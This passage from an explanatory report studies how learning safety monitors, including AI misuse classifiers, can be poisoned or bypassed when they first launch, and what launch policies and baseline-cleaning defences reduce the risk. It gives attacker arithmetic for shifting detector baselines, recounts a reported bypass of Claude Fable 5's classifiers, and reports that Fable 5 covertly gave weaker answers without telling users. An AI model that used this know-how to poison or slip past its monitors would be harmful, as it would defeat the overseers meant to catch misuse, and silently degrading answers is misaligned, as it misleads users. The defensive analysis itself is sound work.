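The 1% figure understates the attacker's influence, because the attack messages were very long. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail. An operator who wants to limit an attacker's share of the training data should therefore measure it in the units the monitor learns from, which for SpamBayes are words as well as messages.

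Nelson and colleagues reported the broad attack only at 10,000 training messages and the targeted one only at 5,000, so their results do not show whether a newer filter with less training mail would have done worse. The scoring method suggests that attacking one would have taken fewer messages. A word's score depends mainly on the fractions of spam and of legitimate mail that contain it, so the attack's effect depends roughly on the attacker's share of the training mail. A 1% share is 5 messages in a filter trained on 500, compared with about 100 in one trained on 10,000. SpamBayes does pull the scores of rarely seen words towards a neutral value, which would slightly weaken the effect of those 5 messages.

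### Attackers need time to learn

In the experiments so far, the attacker has either detailed knowledge or a method that requires very little knowledge. Real attackers often start with neither, and they are also unfamiliar with a new system.

In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) measured how soon security flaws were reported in 700 releases of 38 popular programs, including operating systems and web browsers. In 62% of releases, the time from release to the first publicly reported exploitable flaw was longer than the time from the first flaw to the second. The first interval was typically 1.54 times as long as the second, and the median wait for the first flaw was 110 days. Bugs in general follow a different pattern, as programmers usually find the most soon after a release.

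Clark and colleagues call this early period a honeymoon and attribute it mainly to attackers' unfamiliarity with the software. As evidence, 77% of the first flaws also existed in earlier versions, where no one had reported them, so they were probably not easy to find. The honeymoon ratio was also almost twice as high for flaws in new code as for inherited ones. But they mention other possible causes, such as a first discovery drawing more attackers to the same program.

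These numbers come from public reports, so they leave out flaws that attackers found and kept secret. Releases of the same program also share a lot of code, so the sample contains far fewer than 700 independent cases. About a fifth of the first flaws were already public when the release came out. Once Clark and colleagues counted these flaws, the median wait fell to 83 days and the typical ratio to 1.0, so the median release had no honeymoon. A new AI monitor may also have no honeymoon if it launches with a weakness to jailbreaks developed against older systems.

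In 2014, *Moving Targets*, by Clark, Collis and colleagues, compared reported flaws in two versions of the Firefox browser, one with frequent new releases and an extended version that changed less often. The two versions shared a code base, which removed many other possible explanations. The paper reported that frequent releases did not lead to higher vulnerability rates and that new, unfamiliar code took time to exploit. Three of the four researchers had also worked on the 2010 study, so this is not an independent confirmation.

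The same three researchers suggested in a short position paper, *Blood in the Water*, that honeymoons also occur outside ordinary software. They counted published attacks on one family of security protocols and found one in 1995 and four in each of the next two years. They describe their evidence as a "cursory initial analysis". Still, a protocol, like a frozen classifier, keeps the same design while attackers study it. If frozen classifiers follow this pattern, the most dangerous period may begin with the first published bypass, whatever the classifier's age. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) cites earlier research showing a similar effect of publicity on software, where disclosing a flaw or releasing its patch leads to more attacks in the short run.

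Attackers may no longer need months to learn a system. Mozilla announced in 2026 that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Defenders carried out that search, but attackers with a comparable model could study unfamiliar software just as quickly. Claude Fable 5 also needed a new classifier against one jailbreak within weeks of its launch, although that jailbreak involved evasion rather than poisoning.

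### Waiting for the right moment

An attacker who studies the monitor before poisoning it needs more messages, because the monitor keeps collecting honest data. Suppose the chatbot monitor starts with 100 examples, receives 200 honest messages a day and keeps all its data. By the centroid formula, an attacker needs at least 20 messages at launch to move the monitor's centre far enough to hide the furthest web exploit, but at least 1,200 after studying the monitor for 30 days.

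If a monitor retains only recent data, an attacker loses nothing by waiting and can spend six months studying it before attacking. Such a monitor could easily be more exposed later in its deployment than at launch.

A patient attacker can also spread the poisoning over a long time. On artificial signals, Kravchik and colleagues found that with unlimited time they could make their detector accept almost any attack, unless a built-in limit on the network's output prevented it. They consider such long attacks usually impractical, because normal drift would undo the poisoning and a human operator would have more time to notice. Neither obstacle exists if no one inspects an account's baseline and the user's honest behaviour never interrupts the attack.

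### An experiment that would separate the causes

None of the studies above attacked the same monitor at different points in its deployment. An experiment could do this offline by replaying vetted traffic to copies of one monitor, with no risk to real users. Each copy would start with 100 examples and learn from honest messages for 1, 7, 30 or 180 days. Each would then receive the same number of attack messages, for example 200 a day for five days.

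Older monitors have usually seen more data, so results that vary only age would be hard to interpret. The experiment should therefore vary traffic and memory size separately. The table shows how many examples each copy would hold when the attack begins.

| Honest messages a day | Memory size | Day 1 | Day 7 | Day 30 | Day 180 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
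| 200 | 10,000 | 300 | 1,500 | 6,100 | 10,000 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 2,100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

If stored data protects a monitor, the attack should become steadily less successful with age only in the copies with 200 messages a day and a memory of 10,000. All the other copies have full memories by day 7, so their results should barely change after that. If low-traffic and high-traffic copies with equally full memories still differ, the likely cause is dilution, since 200 attack messages are half of the data at low traffic and 9% at high traffic. Repeating the tests with the attacker's share fixed at 10% would check this. Results for a neural classifier that a constant number of examples can poison should vary little across the table.

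The experiment also needs attackers with different amounts of knowledge. Attacks by teams with full access to the monitor's parameters would show how the monitor itself changes with age. Other teams would see it only from outside, either from launch day or for the first time on the day they attack. At day 180, the difference in success between outside teams with six months of experience and those with none would measure how much familiarity helps. Each attack would need a fresh team, because people who have already attacked one copy are no longer beginners.

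Traffic on day 180 may differ from traffic on day 1 for reasons unrelated to the monitor's age, so the researchers should shuffle the recorded days between runs. They should also run an identical, unattacked copy alongside each attacked one to separate poisoning from ordinary drift. Chance affects the results more when the memory is small, so they should repeat every combination several times.

The main results would be the share of harmful test messages that get through and the share of harmless ones that the monitor blocks. Researchers should measure both before the attack, right after it and a month later. A young monitor with room in its memory may be easier to manipulate but also quicker to recover, because new honest messages soon outnumber the messages it already held. The damage from an early attack could then be severe but brief.

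Incident records would be a poor substitute for this experiment, because attackers choose when to attack and companies can count only the bypasses they notice. A cluster of incidents in a product's first month might mean that its monitor was weak, or that the launch attracted a lot of attention.

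## Choosing what the monitor does while it is still learning

Operators usually have to launch a monitor without results from an experiment like that one, but they can still decide how much depends on the monitor's early judgments. They can hold back alerts until the monitor has a baseline, alert from the start and accept the noise, or record the monitor's decisions without acting on them. They can also block broadly at first and narrow the rules later, start with only a few users, or delay the release.

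These choices differ mainly in who bears the consequences of the monitor's inexperience. If the operator holds back alerts, the victims of early attacks bear them. Noisy alerts take up staff time, broad blocking frustrates honest users, and delaying the product costs the company revenue and keeps everyone from using it.

### Holding back alerts

Microsoft Defender for Identity watches a company's login system for signs of an intruder. Some of its alerts depend on a baseline and normally stay off for a learning period. Microsoft gives these lengths for six of them (a domain controller is a server that checks logins):

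| What the alert looks for | Learning period | Threshold settings that skip the wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Login tickets with weaker encryption than usual | 5 days from the start of monitoring | Low |
| Mapping of the network through its address records | 8 days from the start of monitoring | None listed |
| Password guessing | 1 week | Medium or Low |
| Unusual searches of the account directory | 15 days for each computer | Medium or Low |
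| Unusual queries about users and their groups | 4 weeks for each domain controller | Medium or Low |
| Unusual additions to powerful groups | 4 weeks for each domain controller | Low |

Holding back alerts while the detector learns spares staff many false alarms. For example, a program that lists all of a company's accounts every night looks like an intruder exploring the network until the detector has seen it a few times.

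A new installation still has some protection during the learning period. All six alerts have Medium severity, and more than twenty alerts that Microsoft rates High have no learning period. Many of those need no baseline because they detect events that would be suspicious on any network, such as a login ticket for an account that does not exist. The customer mainly loses early warning, because intruders often explore a network and guess passwords before they do anything worse.

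Several of these periods also restart for each new machine. If the company adds a domain controller in its second year, some alerts for that server will not fire for four weeks.

The published learning periods are not entirely reliable. The entry for directory searches gives both 10 days after installation and 15 days per computer. The alert list gives no learning period for attempts to copy password data from a domain controller, but Microsoft's page on thresholds describes a setting that skips one. Microsoft (2025) announced that it would move its older alerts to a new detection platform by early January 2026, and the entry for password guessing in its newer list gives no learning period. A customer who needs to know when an alert becomes active should test it.

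Microsoft says that Entra, its sign-in service, turns off the detection of unfamiliar sign-ins for each new user while it learns their usual locations, devices and browsers. This learning period lasts at least five days, and longer if the system has too little data. A user can enter it again after a long period of inactivity, so an old account can have a cold start too.

A separate Entra detection, which flags implausible travel between sign-ins, has a learning period of 14 days or 10 logins, whichever comes first. For someone who signs in five times a day, that period ends in two days.

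AI companies should be careful about holding back alerts on new accounts, a design that suits a closed organisation with other defences much better than a service that anyone can join. In a company directory, an administrator normally creates each account for a known employee. Anyone can open an account with a public chatbot, so an attacker could stay within the silent period permanently by repeatedly switching to new accounts.

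### Alerting at once

A Defender for Identity customer who does not want to wait for the learning period to end can lower the alert thresholds from the default, High, which produces the fewest alerts. According to Microsoft, alerts set to Medium or Low trigger immediately.

Lowering the threshold can also discard what the detector has learned. On either lower setting, the password-guessing alert doesn't use any earlier learning and triggers after fewer failed passwords. If a customer chooses Low on the first day and never changes it, the alert will still be working without that learning a year later.

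Microsoft also offers a test mode that sets every threshold to Low until an end date the customer chooses, at most 60 days away. It replaced the older "Remove learning period" option in Microsoft's February 2024 update. Microsoft presents test mode as a way for new customers to see what the product can detect, but it could also provide alerts during the silent weeks. Sixty days is about twice the longest learning period in the table. If the product keeps learning in the background, the baselines for existing machines should therefore be ready by the time test mode ends.

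Whether staff can cope with the false alarms depends on how often the monitor raises them before it has learned anything locally. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested a version of Llama Guard without adapting it to the task. It caught 85% of a curated set of violations but also blocked 9% of harmless cases. When malicious instructions were hidden in material that an AI agent reads, it caught only 54% of them and blocked 10% of harmless cases.

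If the chatbot's monitor had a false positive rate of 9%, 200 honest messages a day would produce 18 false alarms, which one employee could check in an hour and a half at five minutes each. With 19,800 honest messages a day, the monitor would produce about 1,780 false alarms, enough to keep nearly 19 people busy full time. At the 0.05% refusal rate Anthropic measured for its classifier, the same traffic would produce only about ten alerts. A busy service can therefore alert immediately only if its monitor is already very accurate.

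Alerting disrupts users less than blocking, because a false alarm takes up staff time but doesn't interrupt anyone's conversation. However, the chatbot can write a phishing email in seconds, before an employee reads the alert. After reading it, staff can close the account to prevent the next email, which is enough when each event does little harm, but not when a single answer could help someone build a weapon.

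### Recording decisions without acting on them

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to software that learns by trial and error, recommends a shadow deployment before new software controls any part of the system. Developers first run offline tests, stress tests in a simulator and replays of recorded conditions. After the shadow deployment, they let the software control a small part of the system. They deploy it fully only after testing their monitoring and their ability to return to the old version.

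When a company launches its first monitor in shadow mode, no older safeguard is protecting its users, so they are as exposed as if the company had held back the monitor's alerts. Shadow mode is safest when the new monitor replaces or extends one that already works.

The main benefit of shadow mode is that staff can find false positives before users do. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor that checks an AI agent's output for signs of fabricated content, including repeated stock phrases. On its first day in shadow mode, the monitor mistook a legitimate star-rating field shared by about ten sources for a repeated stock phrase. In normal operation, this false alarm would have recurred every day. The developers corrected the rule the same day, and the monitor then ran for 26 days without an alert.

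Those 26 quiet days are weaker evidence than they seem. If false alarms came at random, once every nine days on average, 26 days without one would still happen about 5% of the time. A lack of alerts also can't show whether the monitor missed anything. To measure misses, staff have to insert known harmful examples or check a sample of the traffic by hand.

Shadow mode can also help an operator estimate running costs. In the trial of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the first stage passed 5.5% of traffic to the more expensive second stage. The full system would have let through about 99% of that 5.5%.

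Shadow mode doesn't show how users react to being blocked. Once the monitor starts blocking, some users will reword their requests until one gets through, so it may miss more than the trial suggested. On the other hand, attackers learn nothing from the monitor before enforcement begins, because it never reacts to them.

A monitor that learns during the shadow phase can also be poisoned during it. The operator still has to exclude from training any messages the monitor would have blocked, which is easy to overlook when the monitor isn't blocking anything.

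A monitor can move gradually from recording to acting. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a system that tests each new policy in shadow mode on a sample of live traffic, then enforces it in a limited rollout before making it fully active. Someone independent of the change must approve every activation.

An operator should also decide in advance what happens if no one ends the trial. Some of Microsoft's ready-made access rules start in a report-only state, and if the customer does nothing, Microsoft notifies them and later switches the rules on (*Managed Policies*, 2026). This is a sensible default for a rule that Microsoft has tested with many customers, but it would be risky for a learning monitor that no one has examined. A reminder to a named employee would be safer, as long as it cannot be ignored indefinitely.

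### Blocking broadly and narrowing later: Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's staff themselves retrained Claude Fable 5's deliberately broad classifiers at each step, so the case is evidence about launch policy, not about monitors that learn automatically.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, alongside Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards that was available to a small group of vetted partners. Fable 5's classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier triggered, the less capable Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average.

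Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the term "safety margin" for the zone of harmless requests that a classifier deliberately blocks, and explains that Fable 5's margin was much larger than in any earlier launch. In the chatbot example, suppose a harmful request scores 0.9 and an attacker rewords it to lower the score to 0.7. With a threshold of 0.8, the reworded request gets through. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor still blocks it, but also blocks every harmless request that scores between 0.5 and 0.8.

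Anthropic had also doubled the staff working on these safeguards in the month before launch. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

The launch caused two problems within days. One concerned a hidden safeguard. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the model gave weaker answers to some requests about developing advanced AI without telling users. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers and developers objected strongly, the company apologised and agreed to make the safeguard visible.

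Anthropic's explanation, published by Willison (2026), was that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, and making it robust takes time. The company said it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and ship it quickly, with very few false positives. Hiding a safeguard helps against attackers, who learn from every visible refusal. But honest users can't report a false positive they don't know about, so hiding a new safeguard also deprives its operator of information needed to improve it.

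The other problem was that Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. After the US government learned of their report, it imposed export controls on June 12, three days after the launch, barring foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only borderline material, inside the safety margin, and that less capable models could produce the same results. If so, the margin worked as intended. The conclusion is the company's own, although it says testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that its safeguards were extremely strong. The margin did not prevent the shutdown, which lasted until July 1.

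By then, staff had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. So the first big change to the cybersecurity safeguards after launch broadened them, even though Anthropic had planned to narrow them.

Anthropic released the narrower biology classifier on August 7, almost two months after the launch, and said it reduced fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%. Users with questions about symptoms or lab results benefited most. The classifier still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists could not use the model for much of their work. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, and Axios reported that it would have roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users.

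The broad launch had a commercial cost. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. The alternative was to delay the model until its biology classifier was more precise, which Anthropic estimated would have taken weeks or months.

Broad blocking caused relatively few problems for Anthropic because most users never asked about the blocked subjects, and those who did still got an answer from another capable model. A company whose chatbot exists to answer biology questions could not block as broadly. A smaller company may also have no second model to fall back on, in which case every false positive is a refusal.

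The operator also needs a way to find the harmless messages it blocks. Anthropic began to keep all traffic on these models for 30 days, partly to identify false positives. This matters even more for a learning monitor. If the monitor learns only from messages it accepts, which protects better against poisoning, it never learns from the harmless messages it blocks, and an overly broad block can last indefinitely. Staff have to review a sample of blocked messages and add the harmless ones to the training data themselves.

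### Admitting few users first

Anthropic took the opposite approach with Mythos 5, giving it fewer cybersecurity safeguards than Fable 5 but restricting it to organisations that defend computer systems or run important infrastructure. It also planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology safeguards. Vetting users replaces some of the monitoring, because the operator judges who someone is instead of judging each request.

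Vetting reduces the number of likely attackers but gives each remaining one more influence. Suppose the chatbot opens to 20 users who each send ten messages a day, and one of them is malicious. That user supplies 5% of the data, and in the centroid model they can move the monitor's centre by at most about 0.05 radii on average, just short of the nearest web exploit in Kloft and Laskov's tests. If the malicious user sends 100 messages a day and the others still send ten, the limit rises to 0.53 radii, far beyond the furthest exploit. A small trial therefore needs a cap on how much the monitor can learn from any one user.

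Users selected for a trial also differ from the general public. Cybersecurity professionals, for example, regularly send requests that would look alarming from most people, so a monitor that learns from them may become too tolerant. When the service opens to everyone, the traffic changes and the monitor has something like a second cold start. The operator should keep the trial data separate, or at least not treat it as representative of normal public use.

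Admitting a small random group avoids this problem because its traffic resembles that of the full service, so random admission is better than vetting for finding false positives. It also limits how many people a faulty monitor can affect. But it does not keep attackers out, so vetting is better when a single malicious user could do great harm.

### Delaying the release

In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models after finding that its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models required. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave this account in an essay quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Eadicicco (2026) also reported the pause in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

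Some coverage merged this pause on general release with a training delay described in the same essay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The six weeks don't apply to the release pause, which depends on better classifiers and has no date in Amodei's statement about it.

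In June, the company rejected a delay and released Fable 5 with broad classifiers. In November it waited, saying that more capable models need better classifiers. A wide safety margin helps when attackers can lower a request's score only slightly, but not when they have a technique that makes a harmful request look completely ordinary. If a developer expects such techniques and the model could do enough damage, broadening the classifier is not an adequate substitute for improving it.

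A developer that delays release must also decide whether to use the model internally in the meantime. Johnson quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring and controls. A model that acts on its own can cause harm inside a company even if the employees using it are vetted.

Staff can use a delay to collect examples, test the general classifier and train a better one. But a monitor that learns a baseline of normal use from live traffic will still lack that baseline after a six-month delay, because there has been no use to learn from. The operator has to combine the delay with a small trial or get the baseline from somewhere else.

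### Matching the choice to the service

An operator can treat parts of the monitor differently. Defender for Identity enables some alerts immediately and holds back others that need a baseline. Similarly, a chatbot's monitor could start blocking requests on the first day if a tested general classifier scores them as clearly harmful, while the part that learns local behaviour only records its decisions. This is a good default because the monitor acts on the most recognisable attacks while it is still learning, and an attacker who manipulates the learning part cannot yet change what the system blocks.

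The table applies this reasoning to different services. Its entries are judgments based on the calculations and cases above, none of which compares the six choices on the same monitor. "Low" traffic means hundreds of messages a day and "high" means tens of thousands. Review capacity is "enough" if staff can check all the expected alerts on the day they arrive. Traffic matters less for catastrophic harm, because one missed request could be enough to cause it. An operator whose general classifier fails its tests on that kind of request should delay the release, whatever the review capacity.

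| Harm from one missed event | Traffic | Review capacity | Choice at launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minor and reversible, such as an off-topic answer | Low | Enough | Alert at once and have staff check every alert |
| Minor and reversible | Low | Too little | Hold back alerts, or record decisions for several weeks and check a sample |
| Minor and reversible | High | Enough | Record decisions for a few days, then enforce them for a small random group |
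| Minor and reversible | High | Too little | Record decisions for a few days, then act only on the highest scores |
| Serious but limited, such as help with fraud | Low | Enough | Block clear cases with a general classifier and alert staff to the rest |
| Serious but limited | Low | Too little | Admit a few vetted users, with a cap on what the monitor learns from each |
| Serious but limited | High | Enough | Block clear cases with a general classifier while the learning part only records decisions |
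| Serious but limited | High | Too little | Block broadly, offer a safer fallback, and narrow the block as staff review samples |
| Catastrophic, such as help with a biological weapon | Any | Enough | Block the whole dangerous subject for the public and give vetted users separate access |
| Catastrophic | Any | Too little | Delay the release, or remove the dangerous capability from the public version |

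## Building the first baseline from data that may be contaminated

Whichever launch policy the operator chooses, any part of the monitor that learns local behaviour needs a first baseline, and the traffic it learns from may already contain attacks. Kloft and Laskov's limits do not cover this problem, because they assume a clean start. An operator can reduce the risk in five steps:

1. Start from vetted data collected elsewhere.
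2. Screen local data before the monitor learns from it.
3. Limit how much each source can contribute.
4. Keep a frozen copy of the vetted data and of the first baseline.
5. Record where every example came from.

Most of the experimental evidence is about screening and comes from detectors for computer networks. The argument for the other steps is mainly arithmetic.

### Starting from vetted data

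For the bank's chatbot, the vetted data could be a few thousand customer emails that staff have read and labelled. Even rough prior knowledge helps. In the experiment by Reiss and colleagues, written descriptions of the permitted topics prevented most of the early errors on banking questions.

A monitor that deletes its oldest examples will delete the vetted ones first, so the operator should reserve part of the memory for them. In the centroid model, reserved examples have the same effect as a constant supply of honest traffic. Suppose they fill half the memory and average to the honest centre. An attacker who sends half of the live messages then supplies only a quarter of the stored examples, and the limit on displacement falls from one radius to a third of a radius. The reserve matters even more for a baseline that belongs to one user, because an attacker may supply all the live data.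 Without a reserve, that attacker could move the baseline any distance, but with half the memory reserved they could move it by at most one radius.

Vetted data from elsewhere never quite matches local traffic. If honest local messages centre on a point 0.4 radii from the vetted ones, a monitor that reserves half its window for vetted messages will always be centred 0.2 radii off, and it will flag too many honest messages on one side. Staff can correct this over time by replacing the imported messages with local ones they have checked.

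### Screening with a detector from another network

In 2015 Cisco applied for a patent on a way to keep existing intrusions out of a new baseline, and received it in 2017. *Cold start mechanism to prevent compromise of automatic anomaly detection systems* (Flacher, Mermoud and colleagues, 2017) describes two detectors that work in sequence. The company trains the first on labelled traffic from other networks and installs it on the new network, while the second, which is meant to learn local behaviour, stays inactive. If the first detector finds no anomaly, the second starts to observe the network and treats what it observes as normal.

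If the imported detector raises an alarm, the device reports it to a central controller and local learning stops. An administrator checks whether the alarm is real. If it is false, the controller waits until enough devices elsewhere on the network report the same mistake, then retrains the imported detector and sends out the new version. The patent also describes a library of detectors for behaviour that is unusual but legitimate, such as a scan for printers or the rollout of a new application, so that these events do not hold up learning.

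The patent contains no test results, and the imported detector misses attacks unlike those it trained on. Suppose attackers send 5% of the chatbot's early messages. If the imported detector catches 80% of these, the attackers' share falls to about 1%. If it catches only 43%, as Sangfor's guardrail did with gambling requests before retraining, their share is still about 3%. The second detector, trained on the remaining messages, then learns to treat the missed attacks as normal.

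A poisoning message also doesn't have to look harmful. In Kloft and Laskov's analysis, the best attack points lie just inside the detector's boundary, so it accepts them. An imported detector is therefore better at finding an intruder who was already present when learning began than an attacker deliberately manipulating the learning.

Cisco's rule of stopping all learning after an alarm would need changing for a public chatbot, because a busy one will have false alarms every day, even with a very accurate detector. Anyone could also keep the monitor from learning by sending an obvious attack every few hours. The rule makes sense on a company network, where one alarm may mean that an intruder controls other machines whose traffic looks normal. A chatbot operator could instead set aside the flagged message and everything else from the same account, and learn from the rest.

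### Screening by vote

*Casting out Demons* (Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, 2008) proposes a method that needs no labelled data. The method assumes that any particular attack appears only briefly in a long recording, so most of the recording can be used to check the rest.

The researchers recorded 500 hours of real traffic to three servers. They cut the first 300 hours into 100 three-hour slices and trained a small model of normal traffic on each slice. They then ran all 100 models on every packet (a small unit of network data) from the next 100 hours. If the share of models that classified a packet as abnormal was higher than a threshold *V*, the system discarded the packet. It trained the final detector on the remaining packets.

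Suppose *V* is 0.35 and all the models have equal votes. If an attack appeared in 10 of the 100 slices, the 10 models trained on those slices may accept it, but the other 90 reject it and the system discards it. The attack gets into the final baseline only if it appeared in at least 65 slices.

The researchers tested the method on the last 100 hours, mainly with a detector called Anagram that looks for unfamiliar byte sequences. The recordings already contained attacks on forum software. Without cleaning, Anagram learned these attacks as normal and later missed every one of them.

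| Server | Attacks caught without cleaning | Attacks caught after cleaning | False positives without cleaning | False positives after cleaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| www1 | 0% | 100% | 0.07% | 0.10% |
| www | 0% | 100% | 0.01% | 0.34% |
| lists | 0% | 100% | 0.04% | 0.10% |

Cleaning had more mixed results with a second detector, Payl. The share of attacks Payl caught rose from 0% to 77% on one server, from 40% to 61% on another and from 64% to 87% on the third. But on the first server, the false positive rate also rose from 0.84% to 6.64%.

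Even a false positive rate of 0.10% produces many false alarms on a busy server. On www1 it produced roughly 775 in 100 hours, compared with 99 real attack packets. Cretu and colleagues suggest sending every suspicious packet to a slow, closely monitored copy of the server to see whether it does any damage. If the copy takes 44 times as long as the real server, checking 0.10% of packets makes the average request about 4% slower, while checking 6.64% makes it take nearly four times as long. For an AI monitor, a slower reasoning model could provide this second check, again only if the first screen has few false positives.

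The vote fails when contamination is spread over most of the slices. In a test with the same attack packet inserted into every slice and into the data for the final model, Anagram caught only 29% to 38% of attacks on the three servers. Its false positive rate barely changed, so monitoring that rate would not have revealed the problem.

The researchers repaired poisoned models using data from other sites. Each server builds a model of the traffic it discarded and shares it with the others. If one server has learned an attack as normal but another has discarded it, the first can use the other's model to find and remove it. The researchers poisoned each server in turn with each of four attacks, leaving the other two clean. On average, detection was 45% to 52% before the exchange and 100% after it. Deleting the shared features from the poisoned model took less than half a minute but at least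 roughly doubled false positives. Removing the suspicious packets from the training data took 11 to 33 minutes and avoided that increase.

A company with several chatbots could do something similar. But the exchange fails if the attacker poisons all the chatbots at once, and a malicious partner could use the exchange to make others throw away clean data.

Voting also takes time. Cretu and colleagues used 400 hours of traffic, almost 17 days, to build a cleaned baseline, and false positives increased when they used fewer slices. A chatbot with 200 messages a day would receive about 25 in a three-hour slice, probably too few to train a useful model. With one slice a day for two weeks, an attack would have to appear on at least 10 of the 14 days to survive a vote at *V* = 0.35. That would take an attacker little effort if one message a day is enough to contaminate each model, as one packet was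 with Anagram.

Varying the attack made it easier to remove from the data. The researchers generated 2,100 different versions of a piece of attack code and put 20 in every slice. The 100 small models still rejected all of the versions in the data for the final model, because each one contained mostly unfamiliar byte sequences. This may not hold for AI monitors. A monitor that represents the meaning of a message would treat many rewordings of a request as similar, so an attacker could vary the wording and still make the request look familiar.

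### Reducing the pull of extreme data

*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) presents a detector that can learn from contaminated data without identifying which examples are bad. It relies on robust statistics, which a few extreme values cannot change much. Suppose five messages contain 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 words. If an attacker replaces the last with one of 1,000 words, the average jumps from 10 to about 208, but the median (the middle value) is still 10. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, rises from 1.6 to 443, while the median distance from the median stays at 1.

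ANTIDOTE was a response to attacks on a detector for Abilene, the backbone of a US research network. The detector was meant to catch floods of traffic intended to overwhelm a target. It used principal component analysis to find the few directions in which traffic data varied most, and treated variation in those directions as normal. An attacker who plans to flood one route can send useless traffic along it during the training week. This makes traffic on that route vary more, so the detector treats such variation as normal and may miss the later flood.

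ANTIDOTE chooses its directions using the median distance from the median instead of the standard deviation. It also finds the centre of the data with a kind of median and sets its alarm threshold from medians.

A doctoral thesis by Nelson (2010), *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, describes the tests in detail. In the test closest to a cold start, the detectors trained on one week of poisoned traffic and were then tested on simulated floods. The original detector missed 3.67% of floods after training on clean data, but 28% when an attacker who could see only local traffic had raised the average load in the training data by 10%. ANTIDOTE performed almost as well as the original on clean data and missed about half as many floods at any given level of poisoning.

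Some of the poisoning methods were designed to attack the original detector, which biases the comparison in ANTIDOTE's favor. Of the attackers tested, the one with complete knowledge of the network, including future traffic, did the most damage to the original detector and the least to ANTIDOTE. Nelson lists the worst possible attack on ANTIDOTE as an open question.

The researchers also tested poisoning that grew each week, starting from a clean first week, while the detectors retrained on whatever they had not flagged. When the load on the attacked links grew by 5% a week, the original detector missed half of all floods after three weeks. At 2% a week, it missed more than half after ten weeks, while ANTIDOTE still missed fewer than 20%. Faster poisoning worked against ANTIDOTE for a few weeks and then became less effective, because ANTIDOTE rejected more and more of the attacker's traffic.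 These results come from simulated traffic with no long-term drift. The Abilene recordings changed so much from week to week that the original detector often did badly even without an attack.

Robust statistics work only if most of the data is honest, because an attacker who supplies more than half of it can put the median wherever they like. A smaller share can still shift the median. If the attacker's share is *ε* and all their values are above the median, the median moves up to the point that has a fraction 0.5/(1 − *ε*) of the honest data below it. For normally distributed data, an attacker with 10% of the data can move the median by 0.14 standard deviations, and one with 40% can move it by almost a full standard deviation.

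For example, one of the cruder attacks in the thesis added the same amount of traffic at randomly chosen times. When this shifted about half the data, the detector had trouble telling the original pattern from the shifted one, and the attack remained as effective against ANTIDOTE as before, although its effect was fairly small.

Robust statistics such as the median need most of the data to be honest. If a new chatbot receives 200 honest messages a day, an attacker can outnumber them by sending more than 200. A baseline built for a single malicious user has no honest majority from the start. Robust statistics can also treat an honest minority as outliers. If 10% of a bank's customers write in Spanish, a baseline built on medians may describe only the English messages, and staff would have to add Spanish examples deliberately.

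### Capping what each account contributes

Since voting and robust statistics both fail when an attacker supplies too much of the data, the operator should limit how much the monitor learns from any one account. Suppose the chatbot's monitor remembers 10,000 examples and accepts at most 10 from each account. An attacker who wants to hold 5% of the memory needs 500 examples, and so 50 accounts. Without the cap, one account could supply all 500. The general formula is:

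accounts needed = attacker's share × examples in memory / cap

The cap on examples from any one account has to apply to the whole memory. With a daily limit of 10, an account could still contribute 500 examples in 50 days.

A cap gives less protection while the memory is filling. If 95 honest accounts have contributed 10 examples each, an attacker needs five accounts to supply 5% of the examples. Many honest users will send fewer than 10 messages. If honest users average two, an attacker can fill 5% of a full memory with about 1% of the accounts. Lowering the cap to two would mean the attacker needs 250 accounts instead of 50, but the baseline would then contain little from heavy users, and the monitor might flag them more often.

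How well the cap protects the baseline depends on what an account costs. Fifty accounts cost an attacker $5 at ten cents each, but $1,000 if each needs a $20 subscription. An attacker who can register thousands of accounts for free can ignore the cap. Cretu and colleagues made a related assumption, that a long-lasting attack on many sites would take considerable resources, such as many network addresses. They did not test it, and it is probably too optimistic for a free chatbot.

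An operator can make contamination harder by learning only from paid, verified or long-standing accounts, or by applying one cap to all accounts that share a payment card or device. But waiting for accounts to age prolongs the cold start, attackers can take over old accounts, and honest people sometimes share a device. Learning only from paying customers could also make the monitor less accurate for everyone else.

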